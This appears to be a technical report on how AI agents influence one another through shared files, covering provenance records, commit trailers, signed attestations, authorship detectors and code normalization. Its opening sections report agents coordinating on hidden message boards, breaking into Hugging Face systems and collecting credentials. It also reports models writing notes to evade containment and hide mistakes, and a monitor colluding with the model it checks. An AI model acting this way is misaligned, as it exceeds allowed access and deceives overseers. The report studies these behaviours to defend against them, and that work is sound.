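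In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the store for security reasons, which also erased the messages. By 8 July, agents working on security tests had set up another board. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR (2026), an evaluation group that investigated the incident, estimated that roughly 1,200 agents communicated. Redwood Research, a safety research group that worked with METR, counted over 70,000 messages and files, the first from an agent asking for help with an impossible task.

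Agents on separate tasks had therefore coordinated through shared storage without the kind of hidden message Salem and colleagues describe. The published messages are mostly in rough but readable English, and agents addressed one another by name, so they didn't need a secret convention or the ability to recognise a copy's style. The messages escaped attention because of where they were. An OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the July repair did not learn of its significance.

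The agents acted on what they read. When one asked the others to hold off while it prepared to copy data, they waited. When another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI believes the habit began in training where agents were allowed to work together, and that it carried over to settings where they weren't. Typically, one agent left a note to itself as a memory aid, and others found it and realised they could communicate. The more serious forms became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model mainly responsible. The tendency was in the weights, so it remained after the messages on the board were erased.

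The conditions were extreme. The main model was an internal research model running with reduced safeguards and a very large amount of reasoning. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 security tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent adding credit notes to a parser, by contrast, can finish its task. But an agent in an ordinary company could also get stuck while it has write access to a shared cache or package store. The inventory of writable places should include shared caches and package stores, and an agent should have a permitted way to report that it can't complete a task.

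### Notes to a "future self"

Reports that a model has written to its "future self" can be ambiguous. *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment* discusses a Reuters report of notes "apparently for future versions of itself", which contained instructions for getting around OpenAI's restrictions. The later reader could have been the same agent after its software had condensed the conversation, or an unrelated agent with a separate task. Agents routinely leave notes for themselves, although the instructions in these notes were unusual.

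According to the post, a general note-taking habit was more likely than a deliberate attempt to help unrelated agents. OpenAI's account supports part of that guess, since the message boards often began as one agent's memory aid. But the agents then began cooperating deliberately, so an innocent beginning doesn't make the result harmless.

OpenAI disclosed further cases in September. Forlini reports that during a training run for an unreleased version of Astra, the model wrote notes 27 times telling itself to disregard its normal constraints. In one, it wrote that it should "feel no obligation to be subservient". During its training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes about concealing mistakes from its overseers, including the instruction "Be transparent only if asked".

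*OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) describes 27 notes that models wrote in compaction summaries, so each note passed from an earlier part of an episode to a later part of the same episode. At least one note changed what the model did next. Ordinary rewards can encourage such notes, because a reward at the end of the task also covers the work done after the summary.

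The total of 27 is hard to judge without knowing how many summaries the run produced. An OpenAI researcher called the behaviour relatively infrequent. The notes were in plain language, so a person or a monitoring program could find them by reading the summaries.

In an earlier example, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for Anthropic and found that it sometimes left hidden notes for future instances of itself in an effort to undermine its developers' intentions. The system prompts invited this sort of reasoning, and Apollo judged that the attempts would probably have failed in practice. The finding shows that a model can produce such notes when encouraged, but it doesn't establish whether one would do so in an ordinary project.

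An engineer assessing a new report of this kind should find out who could read the note, whether the writer and reader shared a task or a reward, and whether the reader's behaviour changed. In the invoice project, a note that A writes and B never opens is a reason to worry about A, but it hasn't affected B.

### How values could spread through notes

A single bad note matters more if later episodes repeat it. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argues that an initially rare attitude could become common this way. In its example, a model occasionally objects to how its developer treats AI systems, and now and then an instance writes a note encouraging later instances to act on the objection. Those instances read the note, some add to it, and acting on the objection becomes a lasting aim.

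The argument relies on a selection effect. Stored notes could over-represent the aims of a small minority of instances, because an instance that wants long-term influence has a reason to write to later instances that one focused only on finishing its task lacks. The post counts shared codebases and team chat as long-term memory, so the argument also applies to projects that don't use a memory product.

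Whether an idea spreads depends on how many later episodes read each note and how many of those restate it somewhere new. Suppose 20 episodes read each note. If 10% of them restate it in another file, each note leads to two more and the idea spreads. If 2% do, each note leads to 0.4 more on average, and the idea will probably die out. Ideas in an instruction file spread particularly well because every session in the project loads it. The comma rule could spread this way too, with no values or intentions involved.

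Testing a model before deployment might miss coordination through shared files. The tester sees the model with empty or artificial notes, but coordination would develop over a long chain of real sessions, each changing what the next one reads. A large set of fake notes doesn't fully solve the problem, because nobody has selected and rewritten them over months of work.

When Redwood Research published the argument, it called the risk speculative and said there were no clear examples. OpenAI's message boards are the closest example, since agents there took on one another's goals and some began collecting access and credentials for the group. But this happened over days, among agents working on related tests, so it doesn't show that an attitude can survive for months in a codebase and change how a model behaves on unrelated work.

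The proposed countermeasures take fairly little effort. A team can keep memory in readable text, divide it into separate stores, delete it periodically, and run a monitor that has no access to it. The invoice company could do the last of these by occasionally running C without the project's memory and instruction files and comparing its verdict with the usual one. C would lose useful context, so some disagreements would be false alarms. The company could also ask the model to check its notes for signs of trouble, but a model already influenced by a note may not report it.

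### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning, which often comes up in discussions of hidden messages, works through training. A developer gives a "teacher" model some trait and has it write text unrelated to that trait. Another model, the "student", trains on the text and picks up part of the trait. The two usually have to come from the same base model. In the best-known example, a student came to prefer owls after training on number sequences from a teacher with that preference.

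Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, extended this to more complicated traits. In one experiment, they made a teacher cheat at a chess task by adding a pattern to its activations rather than by training it. Its student, trained only on number sequences, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% before training. Another student improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters after training on its teacher's answers to unrelated requests.

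The letter-counting student learned from the teacher's text alone, but some transfers relied on information that project files don't contain. In the hardest experiment, a student had to learn the outputs of a small random neural network. When it trained on the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next tokens, its answers explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's. Its answers explained none of the variation when it trained on the teacher's text, though it learned the right answer format.

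The effect may also depend on how the student is trained. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, but not when they trained all the weights. The effect was also stronger when the system prompt matched the one used in training. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals with the matching prompt, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. The untrained model mentioned them in 8.9%. Dubiński and colleagues' students also used LoRA, so their stronger results don't show that the effect occurs without it.

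B's weights don't change when it reads A's parser, so these experiments are not evidence that A could influence B through the file, but they don't rule it out either. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) studies a related effect, involving associations between numbers and animals, in models whose weights stay fixed. It also warns that a careless scoring method produced a positive result that came from the width of the numbers. The study doesn't involve code, or an episode using such associations to communicate.

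The distinction would matter more if the invoice company fine-tuned a model on its own repository. Much of that code could come from the same base model, and traits transfer most readily when the base model is shared. The company would then need to test the trained model on behaviour unrelated to invoices, because removing suspicious statements from the training files might not remove a transferred trait.

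## Recording which model wrote what

To test whether the wording of A's files affects B, an engineer has to replace them with another author's versions, so the engineer needs to know which files A wrote. Models are bad at recognising their own code, and Git may list only the engineer whose account A was using. The best time to record authorship is when the model produces the text, because the software running the session already has that information.

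### What a useful record contains

Suppose the company had kept a provenance record for each episode of the invoice project:

| | Episode A | Episode B | Episode C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and tool | Model version 1, coding agent 3.2 | Model version 2, coding agent 3.6 | Model version 2, review tool 1.4 |
| Session | Session A, 3 March, started by engineer 1 | Session B, 14 April, started by engineer 2 | Session C, 14 April, started automatically |
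| Inputs read | Request, instruction file, three American invoices | Request, instruction file, A's parser and design note | Review request, instruction file, B's description and changed lines |
| Output | Parser (lines 1–140), tests, design note | Parser (lines 141–190), change description | Comment approving B's change |
| Later human edits | Engineer 1 renamed a field on line 52 | None | None |

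The inputs are the most valuable part of the record because they show what the author's name alone can't. When the German supplier complains, an engineer can see that the comma rule came from three American invoices, that B built on it, and that C approved the change without opening the parser.

A session log can list the files and the version of each. It can't show which ones mattered, since a model might open 40 files and use two. The model's own explanation of a choice is worth saving as a comment, but not as evidence.

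The record needs the exact model version because a product can keep its name when the model behind it changes. It also needs later edits because the original author's text may not survive for long. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) found an `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` file in 26% of 22,854 popular GitHub projects. About a third of these projects' instructions had some trace of a generator, a tool, text shared with other projects, or a first commit marked as AI-assisted. Someone had edited 82% of them since they were created, so a label naming only the first author would often be incomplete.

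### Commit trailers

Git saves changes in commits, each with a message. A trailer is a line in a fixed format at the end of that message, such as `Co-Authored-By: Claude`. Claude Code adds a trailer by default, which can include the model's name. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) counts 7.8 million commits with Claude's trailer over 13 months, from 185,517 authors. Other agents appear as the commit's main author or add a line such as "Generated by", according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), and some don't identify themselves.

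Trailers take almost no effort to add, and anyone with the repository can search for them. But they are easy to leave out. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent or Human?* that Claude Code lets users replace the trailer with any text and that Cursor, another coding tool, lets them turn it off. Microsoft changed its code editor's default for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases.

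Labels can go missing even when nobody is hiding anything. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a mathematics project in which language models generated every commit. Only 788 of the 2,778 commits (28.4%) had an agent's name in the author field or a trailer, so a search for agent names would miss the rest. Early sessions ran on developers' own computers and used their Git accounts, and the team set up separate accounts and trailers only later.

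A trailer also applies to a whole commit, even if a person wrote half of it. When engineers squash several commits into one, the new message may lose the trailers, or keep them without showing which lines each one covered. If an engineer copies `parse_amount` into another project, the trailer isn't copied with it. After code is reformatted, the trailer is still in the history, but a search for the last commit to change a reformatted line finds the formatting commit.

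### Projects that don't want the label

Some projects forbid these labels. Zarzycki found that, among repositories whose instruction files had rules on commit messages, 7.5% prohibited crediting AI and about half as many required it. For rules on pull requests, more required disclosure (5.8%) than prohibited it (1.9%). A small model classified these rules and nobody corrected the totals, so they are rough estimates.

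A project can have both kinds of rule. A message on the Linux kernel's mailing list points out that Kubernetes, a large open-source project, requires contributors to disclose AI help but forbids AI trailers in commits. An agent that reads only the Git history therefore can't learn that a model helped, though a reader of the pull request can.

Linux tried the opposite policy in 2026 and dropped it within months. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) describes rules that called for an `Assisted-by` tag on patches that had AI help. The tag originally named the agent and model version, but a change in July reduced it to `Assisted-by: LLM`. The explanation in Corbet's *[PATCH] coding-assistants* (2026) is that naming models gave "free advertising to proprietary software companies" and little useful information. At least one maintainer was already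 removing the tags before applying patches.

Corbet recalled two reasons for recording the model. If a copyright ruling went against one model, the project could find the commits the ruling might affect. If a model turned out to be prone to a certain kind of security flaw, maintainers could find the code it had written. Both uses require the model's name, so the shorter tag had already lost most of the benefit.

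By October, about 10% of the 18,533 commits in Linux 7.3 had the tag, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Developers believed actual AI use was much higher. Many contributors didn't know about the rule, and others ignored it. The current version of the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* no longer calls for the tag, but it still bars AI agents from adding the `Signed-off-by` line, which a person uses to take legal responsibility.

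Maintainers still want to know how a patch was made. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes a report that they would like this information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. That helps reviewers, but is much less useful to someone investigating a file two years later.

In PHP Boy Scout's *AI attribution belongs in the docs, not the commit* (2026), a developer makes a reasonable case for leaving AI attribution out of commit messages. The developer compares a commit to a signature on a contract. The person who approves the change is responsible for all of it, and naming a model could suggest otherwise. The developer still credits models in documentation and specifications, which are more like film credits.

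That argument is about responsibility, so a company can accept it and still keep a private record of which model wrote what. The same post shows why software, rather than the model, should write that record. The developer had told the agent not to add its trailer but had to repeat the instruction in new sessions. In one tool, the model replaced the human author's name with its own in the pages it generated.

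### Line-level records

Agent Trace is a format for recording which lines a model wrote. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), published in January as a request for comments, lists four kinds of contributor: human, AI, mixed and unknown. A shortened record for episode B might look like this:

```json
{
  "vcs": {"type": "git", "revision": "commit from B"},
  "files": [{
    "path": "parser.py",
    "conversations": [{
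      "url": "link to session B",
      "contributor": {"type": "ai", "model_id": "provider/model-version-2"},
      "ranges": [{"start_line": 141, "end_line": 190, "content_hash": "..."}]
    }]
  }]
}
```

A full record also needs an ID, a format version and a time. The line numbers refer to the file as it was in B's commit. To find out who wrote the current line 160, an engineer runs `git blame` to find the commit that last changed it, looks up that commit's record, and checks which range contains the line.

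Reformatting breaks this chain, since `blame` then finds a commit that only changed spacing. The content hash is a short fingerprint computed from the text of a range, so a tool can match a function that someone has moved or copied unchanged. Any edit within the range changes the hash. The company should therefore run its formatter before creating the record, or create a new record each time the formatter runs.

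Agent Trace doesn't specify where to keep the records, and it leaves the handling of rebases and merges to the tools that use it. (A rebase recreates commits on top of newer work, which gives them new identifiers.) One storage option is `git notes`, which attaches text to a commit without changing the commit. Git doesn't carry notes through a rebase unless someone has configured that. It also doesn't share them by default when people push or fetch, so a team can easily overlook that its records are all on one laptop.

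The open-source tool agentdiff follows this format and works with Claude Code, Codex, Copilot, Cursor and others. It saves the agent, the model, the line ranges and an excerpt from the prompt, and signs the record. Each record has its own permanent ID, so squashing commits doesn't destroy it. Something still has to match the old record to lines in the new commit, which is harder if an engineer has edited those lines.

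The format has no dedicated field for an episode's inputs, so an ordinary record for B would not mention the design note. The format can link to other resources, though. A user in the Cursor forum thread *A local-first notebook for AI workflows that need an execution trail* suggests keeping each run's inputs in a separate file and using Agent Trace only for lines of code, which would suit the invoice company. The separate file should contain the list of inputs itself, since a link to a conversation is useless once the transcript is gone.

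In April 2026, Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) reported early interest from teams and rated the format "Assess", meaning it was worth looking into. The format is probably still used far less than trailers. Of the 1,226 repositories that Horikawa and colleagues studied, 906 had at least one commit with Claude's trailer, though the study selected repositories that were already receiving pull requests from agents.

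### Signed attestations

Anyone who can edit a trailer or an unsigned record can falsify it. An attestation is a signed statement about a particular file. In-toto, an open framework for securing software supply chains, divides the statement into a subject, which identifies the file by its hash, and a predicate, which contains the claims. A verifier checks the signature, recalculates the file's hash and compares it with the hash in the subject. If even one character of the file has changed, the two hashes will differ.

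SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) uses this structure to describe how software was built. Its build provenance links a finished package to the source code, build service and settings that produced it. SLSA also has a source track for controls on changes to a repository. The package registries npm and PyPI accept build attestations, and GitHub can generate them, so the technique is well established for finished packages.

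Build provenance for the invoice parser would show which commit the program running in accounts came from, but not that a model wrote lines 141 to 190. In-toto lets organisations define their own predicates, so the company could sign a statement recording B's model, session, inputs and line ranges.

A signature proves that the holder of a key made a statement, but not that the statement is true. If B could use the signing key, it could sign a false list of inputs. The software that runs the session should therefore create and sign the record, somewhere the agent can't reach. SLSA's strictest build level likewise requires that user-defined steps can't access the signing key.

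Signatures don't solve the other problems either. After a reformat, the old attestation no longer matches the file and the company needs a new one. When someone copies a function into another file, the attestation doesn't go with it. If an engineer pastes in code from a chatbot, the system may sign an accurate statement that the engineer committed it, with no record that a model wrote it.

### Tracking origins while an agent runs

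All of these methods describe a file after an episode has produced it. Two research systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, track where information came from while the episode is running and use that to restrict what the agent can do. Both were designed to stop an outsider's text from hijacking an agent.

CaMeL, by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, separates planning from reading. One model receives the user's request and writes a small program to carry it out. Another model, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted documents. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value with where it came from and who may receive it. A value calculated from others inherits their labels, and the software checks these labels before every tool call. Suppose an invoice contains an instruction to send payment to a new bank account. If the company had a rule that bank details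 can't come from an invoice, the software would block the update, however persuasive the wording.

FIDES, from Microsoft, labels information by how much the agent can trust it and how confidential it is. Once the planning model has read something untrusted, FIDES limits the model's later actions. The model can avoid these limits by storing the untrusted text in a variable and passing it along unread.

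If such labels stayed attached to A's text in the design note, B would receive the comma rule marked as an inference from three supplier invoices. But a plain text file has no place to store the labels, so they would be lost when episode A ended unless the company saved them in its provenance record.

Either system would be hard to use for coding. An agent fixing a bug usually has to read error messages and files before planning its next step, and each change may depend on everything it has read. After an hour, nearly every line could have the same long list of sources. Both systems were research prototypes when they appeared, and adding one to an existing coding agent would mean changing how the agent runs its tools. The method makes more sense for a narrow task with clear risks, such as reading and paying invoices.

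### Inferring the author afterwards

Without a record, the company can only estimate who wrote a file. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's provider adds during generation and a matching detector can find later, so it requires the provider's cooperation. Code is hard to watermark because the next token is often nearly certain, and changing it could break the program. Rewriting can also remove the pattern, and Barkhordar and Thapa cite work in which some detectors did no better than chance on obfuscated code. A surviving watermark would show which provider's model produced the text, but probably not which session.

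A classifier trained on examples of known authorship doesn't need the provider's help, and it can do very well under laboratory conditions. Besides the JavaScript results mentioned earlier, Barkhordar and Thapa cite a 2025 study in which a classifier correctly identified which of five models wrote a C program 95% of the time. Removing comments lowered its accuracy by about 7 points. They also cite 2026 research showing that even identifying a model's family remains difficult when the code differs from the classifier's training data.

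Commits in real projects are much harder to attribute. Horikawa and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits, about 2.8 million of them from after coding agents became common. They removed trailers and other signatures, trained several detectors, and tested them on repositories the detectors had not seen. The best scored an AUROC of 0.859, the measure used earlier for patch ratings. Agents had made 5.9% of the test commits. At the chosen threshold, the detector caught half of the agents' commits, and only a third of the commits it flagged were labelled as an agent's.

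Some of those apparent false alarms may have been correct. The researchers counted a commit as human if it had no recognised sign of AI, and they warn that this label is unreliable. One pull request they describe changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines with no agent signature. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, but the contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion, and neither the code nor the history showed who was right.

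Most of the detectors' success came from the commit message and the size of the change. Claude Code's messages typically had 73 words, while people's had 10. When the researchers compared commits of similar size from the same repository, language and month, the best detector's AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.860 to 0.600. The detectors could easily mistake a person who writes long messages for an agent, and could miss an agent told to be brief.

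Detectors did worst with agents missing from their training data. The AUC of the detector that scored 0.859 fell to 0.524 for Claude Code, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Another detector still had an AUC of 0.702, but at a threshold chosen using the other agents, it caught only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. Detection can also get worse over time. One detector's AUC for Copilot fell from 0.83 to 0.61 within ten months, as fewer of Copilot's commits used a standard message template.

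Even a very good detector can mislead a team that ignores how common model-written files are. Suppose it flags 95% of model-written files and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones, and models wrote 30% of the files:

```text
P(model wrote it | flagged) = (0.95 × 0.30) / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70)
                            = 0.285 / 0.320
                            ≈ 0.89
```

In a project with 1,000 files, it would flag 285 of the 300 that models wrote and 35 of the 700 that people wrote. About 89% of the flags would be right. The same detector gives very different results in other projects:

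| Share of files that models wrote | Flagged files that a model wrote | Unflagged files that a person wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9% | 54% | 99.7% |
| 30% | 89% | 98% |
| 95% | 99.7% | 50% |

In a codebase like the one Lopopolo described, where models wrote nearly everything, a flag adds little information, and an unflagged file is about as likely to come from a model as from a person. The best detector in the study of real commits also did much worse than 95% and 5%, catching about 50% of agent commits and wrongly flagging about 6% of the others. If agents had made 30% of the commits, its flags would be right about 77% of the time, but it would still miss half of the agents' commits. A classifier can help decide which unlabelled files to look at first, but it shouldn't fill in the author field.

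### Marking laws

The EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate "synthetic audio, image, video or text content" to mark the output in a machine-readable way. Its wording doesn't mention source code, so whether it covers a parser depends on how broadly regulators and courts interpret "text". Organisations that use such systems have a separate duty to disclose, but it concerns text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, which would not normally include an internal design note.

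McCoubrey reports in *The week AI started tagging itself* (2026) that new Claude models launched in the EU from 2 August 2026 will support machine-readable marking, and that Anthropic plans to extend this worldwide. This could help the company spot text pasted in from a chatbot. But the Act requires a mark to show only that the text is artificial, so the company would still need its own record of the episode and its inputs.

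Copyright may give some companies another reason to keep records. LPAR quotes US Copyright Office guidance telling applicants to claim the human-written portions of a work that includes AI-generated text, which is hard if nobody knows which portions those are. The post also argues that removing AI tags will make the Linux kernel's licence unenforceable in the US. That claim goes well beyond the quoted guidance, and the post concedes that case law hasn't settled the matter.

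### What a team can do with records

If A had hidden a message in the parser, a provenance record would help the company find everything that depended on A's work and decide what to do about it. But the record does not remove anything from a file, and a signed attestation would only show that the parser reached B unchanged.

Suppose the accounts department reports the German invoice. The engineer finds A's record, sees the three samples, and searches for later episodes that read the parser or the design note. That search finds B's credit-note function and any other code built on the same guess. The company can then keep the design note out of new sessions until someone corrects it, and review the affected code again with German invoices in the tests.

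Records also help when the problem is in the model. If version 1 turns out to mishandle currencies, the company can list the code that version 1 wrote and check the payment code first. When C must choose between its own model's solution and another author's, the review tool can use the record to send the choice to a different model or a person. None of this works well if the records are as incomplete as the mathematics project's.

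The records can also return as model inputs. A later agent may open a prompt excerpt stored in the repository, and the excerpt could contain a supplier's details or an old instruction. The invoice company should keep full records in a separate store that coding agents can't read by default, and put only an ID in the commit.

### Whether the reviewing model should see the label

C could do a better job if it were told that the comma rule came from three American invoices and that nobody in accounts had confirmed it. Telling it that Claude or GPT wrote the function is much less useful. In the tests described earlier, naming an author hardly changed how models rated code, so a warning that "an AI wrote this" probably won't make C more careful.

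The name could also do some harm. Models tend to associate good writing with a few famous model families, so C might decide a close choice by reputation. If copies of a model ever did try to cooperate, they could use an author label to identify each other. These are only possibilities, but C loses little if the company leaves the name out.

The review tool could instead insert a short note from the provenance store: "Number format inferred from three US invoices. Not confirmed by accounts." It should take the confirmation status from the store rather than from a comment in the file, where an agent or an outsider could write "confirmed by accounts." Only a person with access to the invoices should confirm the rule.

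The company can test this with changes that contain known mistakes. It should run C with no note, with only the author's name, and with only the evidence note, then count the mistakes C catches and the correct changes C rejects. If the evidence note makes C reject every function with an unconfirmed input, the company should include the note only where a wrong assumption could cost money.

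## Rewriting files before a model reads them

With a provenance record, the company can tell that episode A wrote the parser, but episode C still reads A's exact wording when it opens the file. The company could instead use software to give C a rewritten copy. C might then be less likely to favour a familiar style, and a hidden signal that depended on A's wording wouldn't reach C.

| Level of rewriting | What it removes | What it leaves | Main cost |
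|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning any text | Characters that don't show on screen | Every visible word and symbol | Damage to text that needs those characters |
| Normalizing code | Comments, docstrings, type hints, local names, layout | The logic, shared names, text in quotation marks | Lost explanations |
| Paraphrasing prose | Most word choice and sentence structure | The meaning, if it goes well | New errors, and the paraphraser's own style |

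None of these would fix the comma rule, because the point of rewriting is to leave the program's behaviour alone.

### Cleaning

Some characters take up no space on screen, such as those that set the direction of Arabic or Hebrew text or control how letters join in Persian and Hindi. An engineer reading a design note wouldn't notice a stray one, but it can still reach the model. Salem and colleagues had models leave hidden marks made of such characters, and a simple cleaning program removed all the marks.

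Removing invisible characters is fast and gives the same result every time. But deleting all of them can break legitimate formatting, so the company shouldn't run the cleaner blindly over supplier names or sample invoices. Unexpected invisible characters in the parser are worth investigating before deleting them, since they could be evidence. Cleaning doesn't affect a reviewer's preference for docstrings or long functions, because those are visible.

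### A function before and after normalization

Suppose episode B wrote this function to total a credit note:

```python
def credit_total(lines: list[str]) -> Decimal:
    """Return the total of a credit note as a negative amount."""
    running_total = Decimal("0")
    for line in lines:
        # The scanner leaves blank lines between items.
        if not line.strip():
            continue
        running_total += parse_amount(line)
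    return -running_total
```

Barkhordar and Thapa wrote a normalizer for Python code like this. It parses the function into a syntax tree, a nested structure that represents the program's statements and expressions. Python's tree has no place for comments or blank lines, so they disappear at this stage. The normalizer then deletes the docstring and type hints, replaces parameters and local names with numbered ones, and prints the tree as code in a standard layout:

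```python
def credit_total(v0):
    v1 = Decimal('0')
    for v2 in v0:
        if not v2.strip():
            continue
        v1 += parse_amount(v2)
    return -v1
```

The names `credit_total`, `parse_amount` and `Decimal` stay unchanged because code elsewhere depends on them. Quoted text stays unchanged too, so error messages keep their original wording.

Normalization also preserves B's way of solving the problem. Another model might have written the whole calculation as a single `sum`, and the two versions would still differ after normalization. In the earlier capacity example, normalization would remove all the free choices if they were local names, but it might remove none if they were choices like whether to use a loop or a `sum`.

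### Effects on recognition and self-preference

Barkhordar and Thapa normalized all 3,084 solutions in their main set of Python exercises. For the five models whose results they checked, the same solutions passed the tests before and after. They repeated 12 of their authorship tests on the normalized code, and ten of the results fell between 43.6% and 57.8%, with no clear difference from guessing. The table shows five of the 12, along with the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the normalized code.

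| Test | Original code | Normalized code | Trained classifier, normalized code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 picks out its own code from Grok 4 Fast's | 81.9% | 45.2% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 picks out its own code from GPT-5's | 30.5% | 56.5% | 93.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 picks out its own code from GPT-5's | 31.5% | 35.3% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex picks out Gemini 2.5 Flash's code from GPT-5's | 76.2% | 57.8% | 96.0% |
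| GPT-5.3-Codex picks out Claude Opus 4.6's code from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's | 7.8% | 39.2% | 80.4% |

GPT-5's solutions were still usually longer than Grok's after normalization, so always picking the longer one would have scored 85%. GPT-5 scored 45%, which is further evidence that it had been relying on documentation.

Only Claude Haiku's and Opus's results still differed from chance, and both models were wrong more often than right. Length seems to explain both results. Haiku picked the longer solution as its own in 64.5% of pairs, although its own was longer in only 16%.

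Claude Haiku's preference for its own code over DeepSeek's also disappeared, going from 11.8 points to −1.1 when measured against Gemini's choices. Haiku and DeepSeek's combined preference for their own code fell from 11.0 points to 4.3, which could be chance.

These results rule out only large effects, because the margins of error on the ten chance-level scores extend as far as 14 points from 50%. The normalizer also removed every cue at once, so the experiment can't show which one mattered. Code full of names like `v1` may also look unlike any model's work.

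Rewriting left plenty of information about the author, which a classifier could still use. It was 93% to 96% accurate on pairs that included GPT-5 and 58% to 83% accurate on the others. When it had to choose among five models, rewriting lowered its accuracy from 73.4% to 40.7%, still about twice the 20% expected from guessing. Barkhordar and Thapa warn that this kind of rewriting "is not anonymization".

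A trained reviewer could still use the information that remains after a file is rewritten, though an untrained one may not. Barkhordar and Thapa cite work by Gardner-Challis and colleagues on monitors, which are models that check another model's work for harmful actions. A monitor trained to recognise code from the model it was checking could still collude with that model after the researchers removed the comments from the code. Monitors without this training recognised the code poorly.

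### Pairs that become identical

Of the 257 pairs of solutions by Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, 2 were identical before normalization and 72 were identical after it. In those 72 pairs, normalization removed every difference that could show which model wrote which solution.

Pairs that become identical after rewriting can make a test misleading, because any judge can only guess on them and will average 50%. Suppose a judge is right about 80% of the 185 pairs that still differ. If the tester includes the 72 identical pairs, the score falls to about 72%, which understates the judge's ability to recognize outputs. Barkhordar and Thapa therefore scored only the pairs that still differed. That leaves fewer pairs and a wider margin of error, and the remaining pairs are those in which the two models solved the problem differently.

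The share of identical pairs ranged from 7% to 11% when GPT-5 wrote one of the two solutions, and from 26% to 33% for three other model combinations. The exercises were short and had few sensible solutions. Two models are much less likely to produce matching versions of a 140-line invoice parser.

### Paraphrasing a design note

A syntax tree can't separate a design note's meaning from its wording, so a model or a person has to restate the note. A's note reads: "Supplier amounts use a comma for thousands and a point for decimals, so the parser removes commas before conversion." A paraphrase might read: "The parser strips commas before converting an amount, because suppliers write thousands with a comma and decimals with a point." The paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the unsupported claim about suppliers.

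Hidden information can survive in the same way if it depends on what a text says. Salem and colleagues tested this with 100 GPT-5.2 responses that had information hidden in their content. An automated judge could recover all of it from 98% of the responses before paraphrasing and 95% afterwards. But paraphrasing removed all the invisible marks from their earlier experiments, because the paraphraser wrote new text without them.

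GPT-5.2 did much worse with the content-based method when it had no help. For those 100 responses, the researchers had told it exactly what information to include. Under conditions like those of their earlier experiments, it got everything right in only 18% of cases. So the signals that best survive paraphrasing were also the hardest to produce, at least for this model. Salem and colleagues think training could help, since small trained models had outperformed much larger untrained ones with the invisible marks.

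The company therefore can't assume that a paraphrased note is free of hidden information. Paraphrasing is more useful against signals in word choice and a reader's preference for a familiar style, though the evidence on preference is mixed.

### Replacing two words, or rewriting everything

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and explain their choices. Each model then judged its own answer against another model's. Mahbub and Feng focused on cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the other model's was right, since favouring its own answer in those cases is clearly a mistake.

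A separate model, Llama-3.3-70B, replaced two words in each judge's own answer with synonyms. This made the judges less likely to identify the answer as their own and more likely to choose the correct one. In an additional test, Mistral Small's accuracy on these cases rose from 26.8% to 33.5%, and GLM-4.5-Air's rose from 60.6% to 63.9%.

Two findings suggest that the new words didn't make the answers worse. The same changes had much less effect on judges that hadn't written either answer, and human raters saw no difference in quality across 500 examples. But when Mahbub and Feng also counted cases where the judge's own answer was right, three of nine judges were less accurate overall after the changes, with the largest drop, 2.8 points, for DeepSeek-V3.

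A more thorough rewrite had the opposite effect. Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers would be in the judge's style. The judges became better at picking out their own answer and more likely to prefer it when it was wrong. With the style differences gone, they seem to have relied on whether they agreed with an answer.

If C's model shares A's guess about commas, rewording the design note is therefore unlikely to make C question it.

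The researchers also had Qwen3-Coder restyle wrong code solutions by two Llama models, which then judged the restyled versions against correct solutions by six other models. Accuracy rose in eight of the 12 combinations and stayed the same in four, while recognition fell in seven and rose in two. Some groups must have been very small, because one rise, from 66.67% to 83.33%, is what a single changed answer out of six would produce.

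In the synonym test, Mahbub and Feng altered only the judge's own answer, which a company can do only if it knows which answer the judge wrote. Normalizing both solutions doesn't require this knowledge, so it is more practical for old files with no provenance record.

### What a later reader loses

In B's function, the comment about the scanner explains why the function skips blank lines. Once the normalizer removes that comment, C's input still includes the check but not the reason for it, so C might suggest deleting the check.

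In *Code-QA-Bench*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of loss by removing the docstrings, comments and documentation files from ten well-known Python projects and having four models answer questions about the code. Average scores fell by less than 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, on questions that could be answered from the code. They fell from 0.931 to 0.860 on questions that depended on the documentation. The missing details included reasons for design decisions and warnings about unusual cases.

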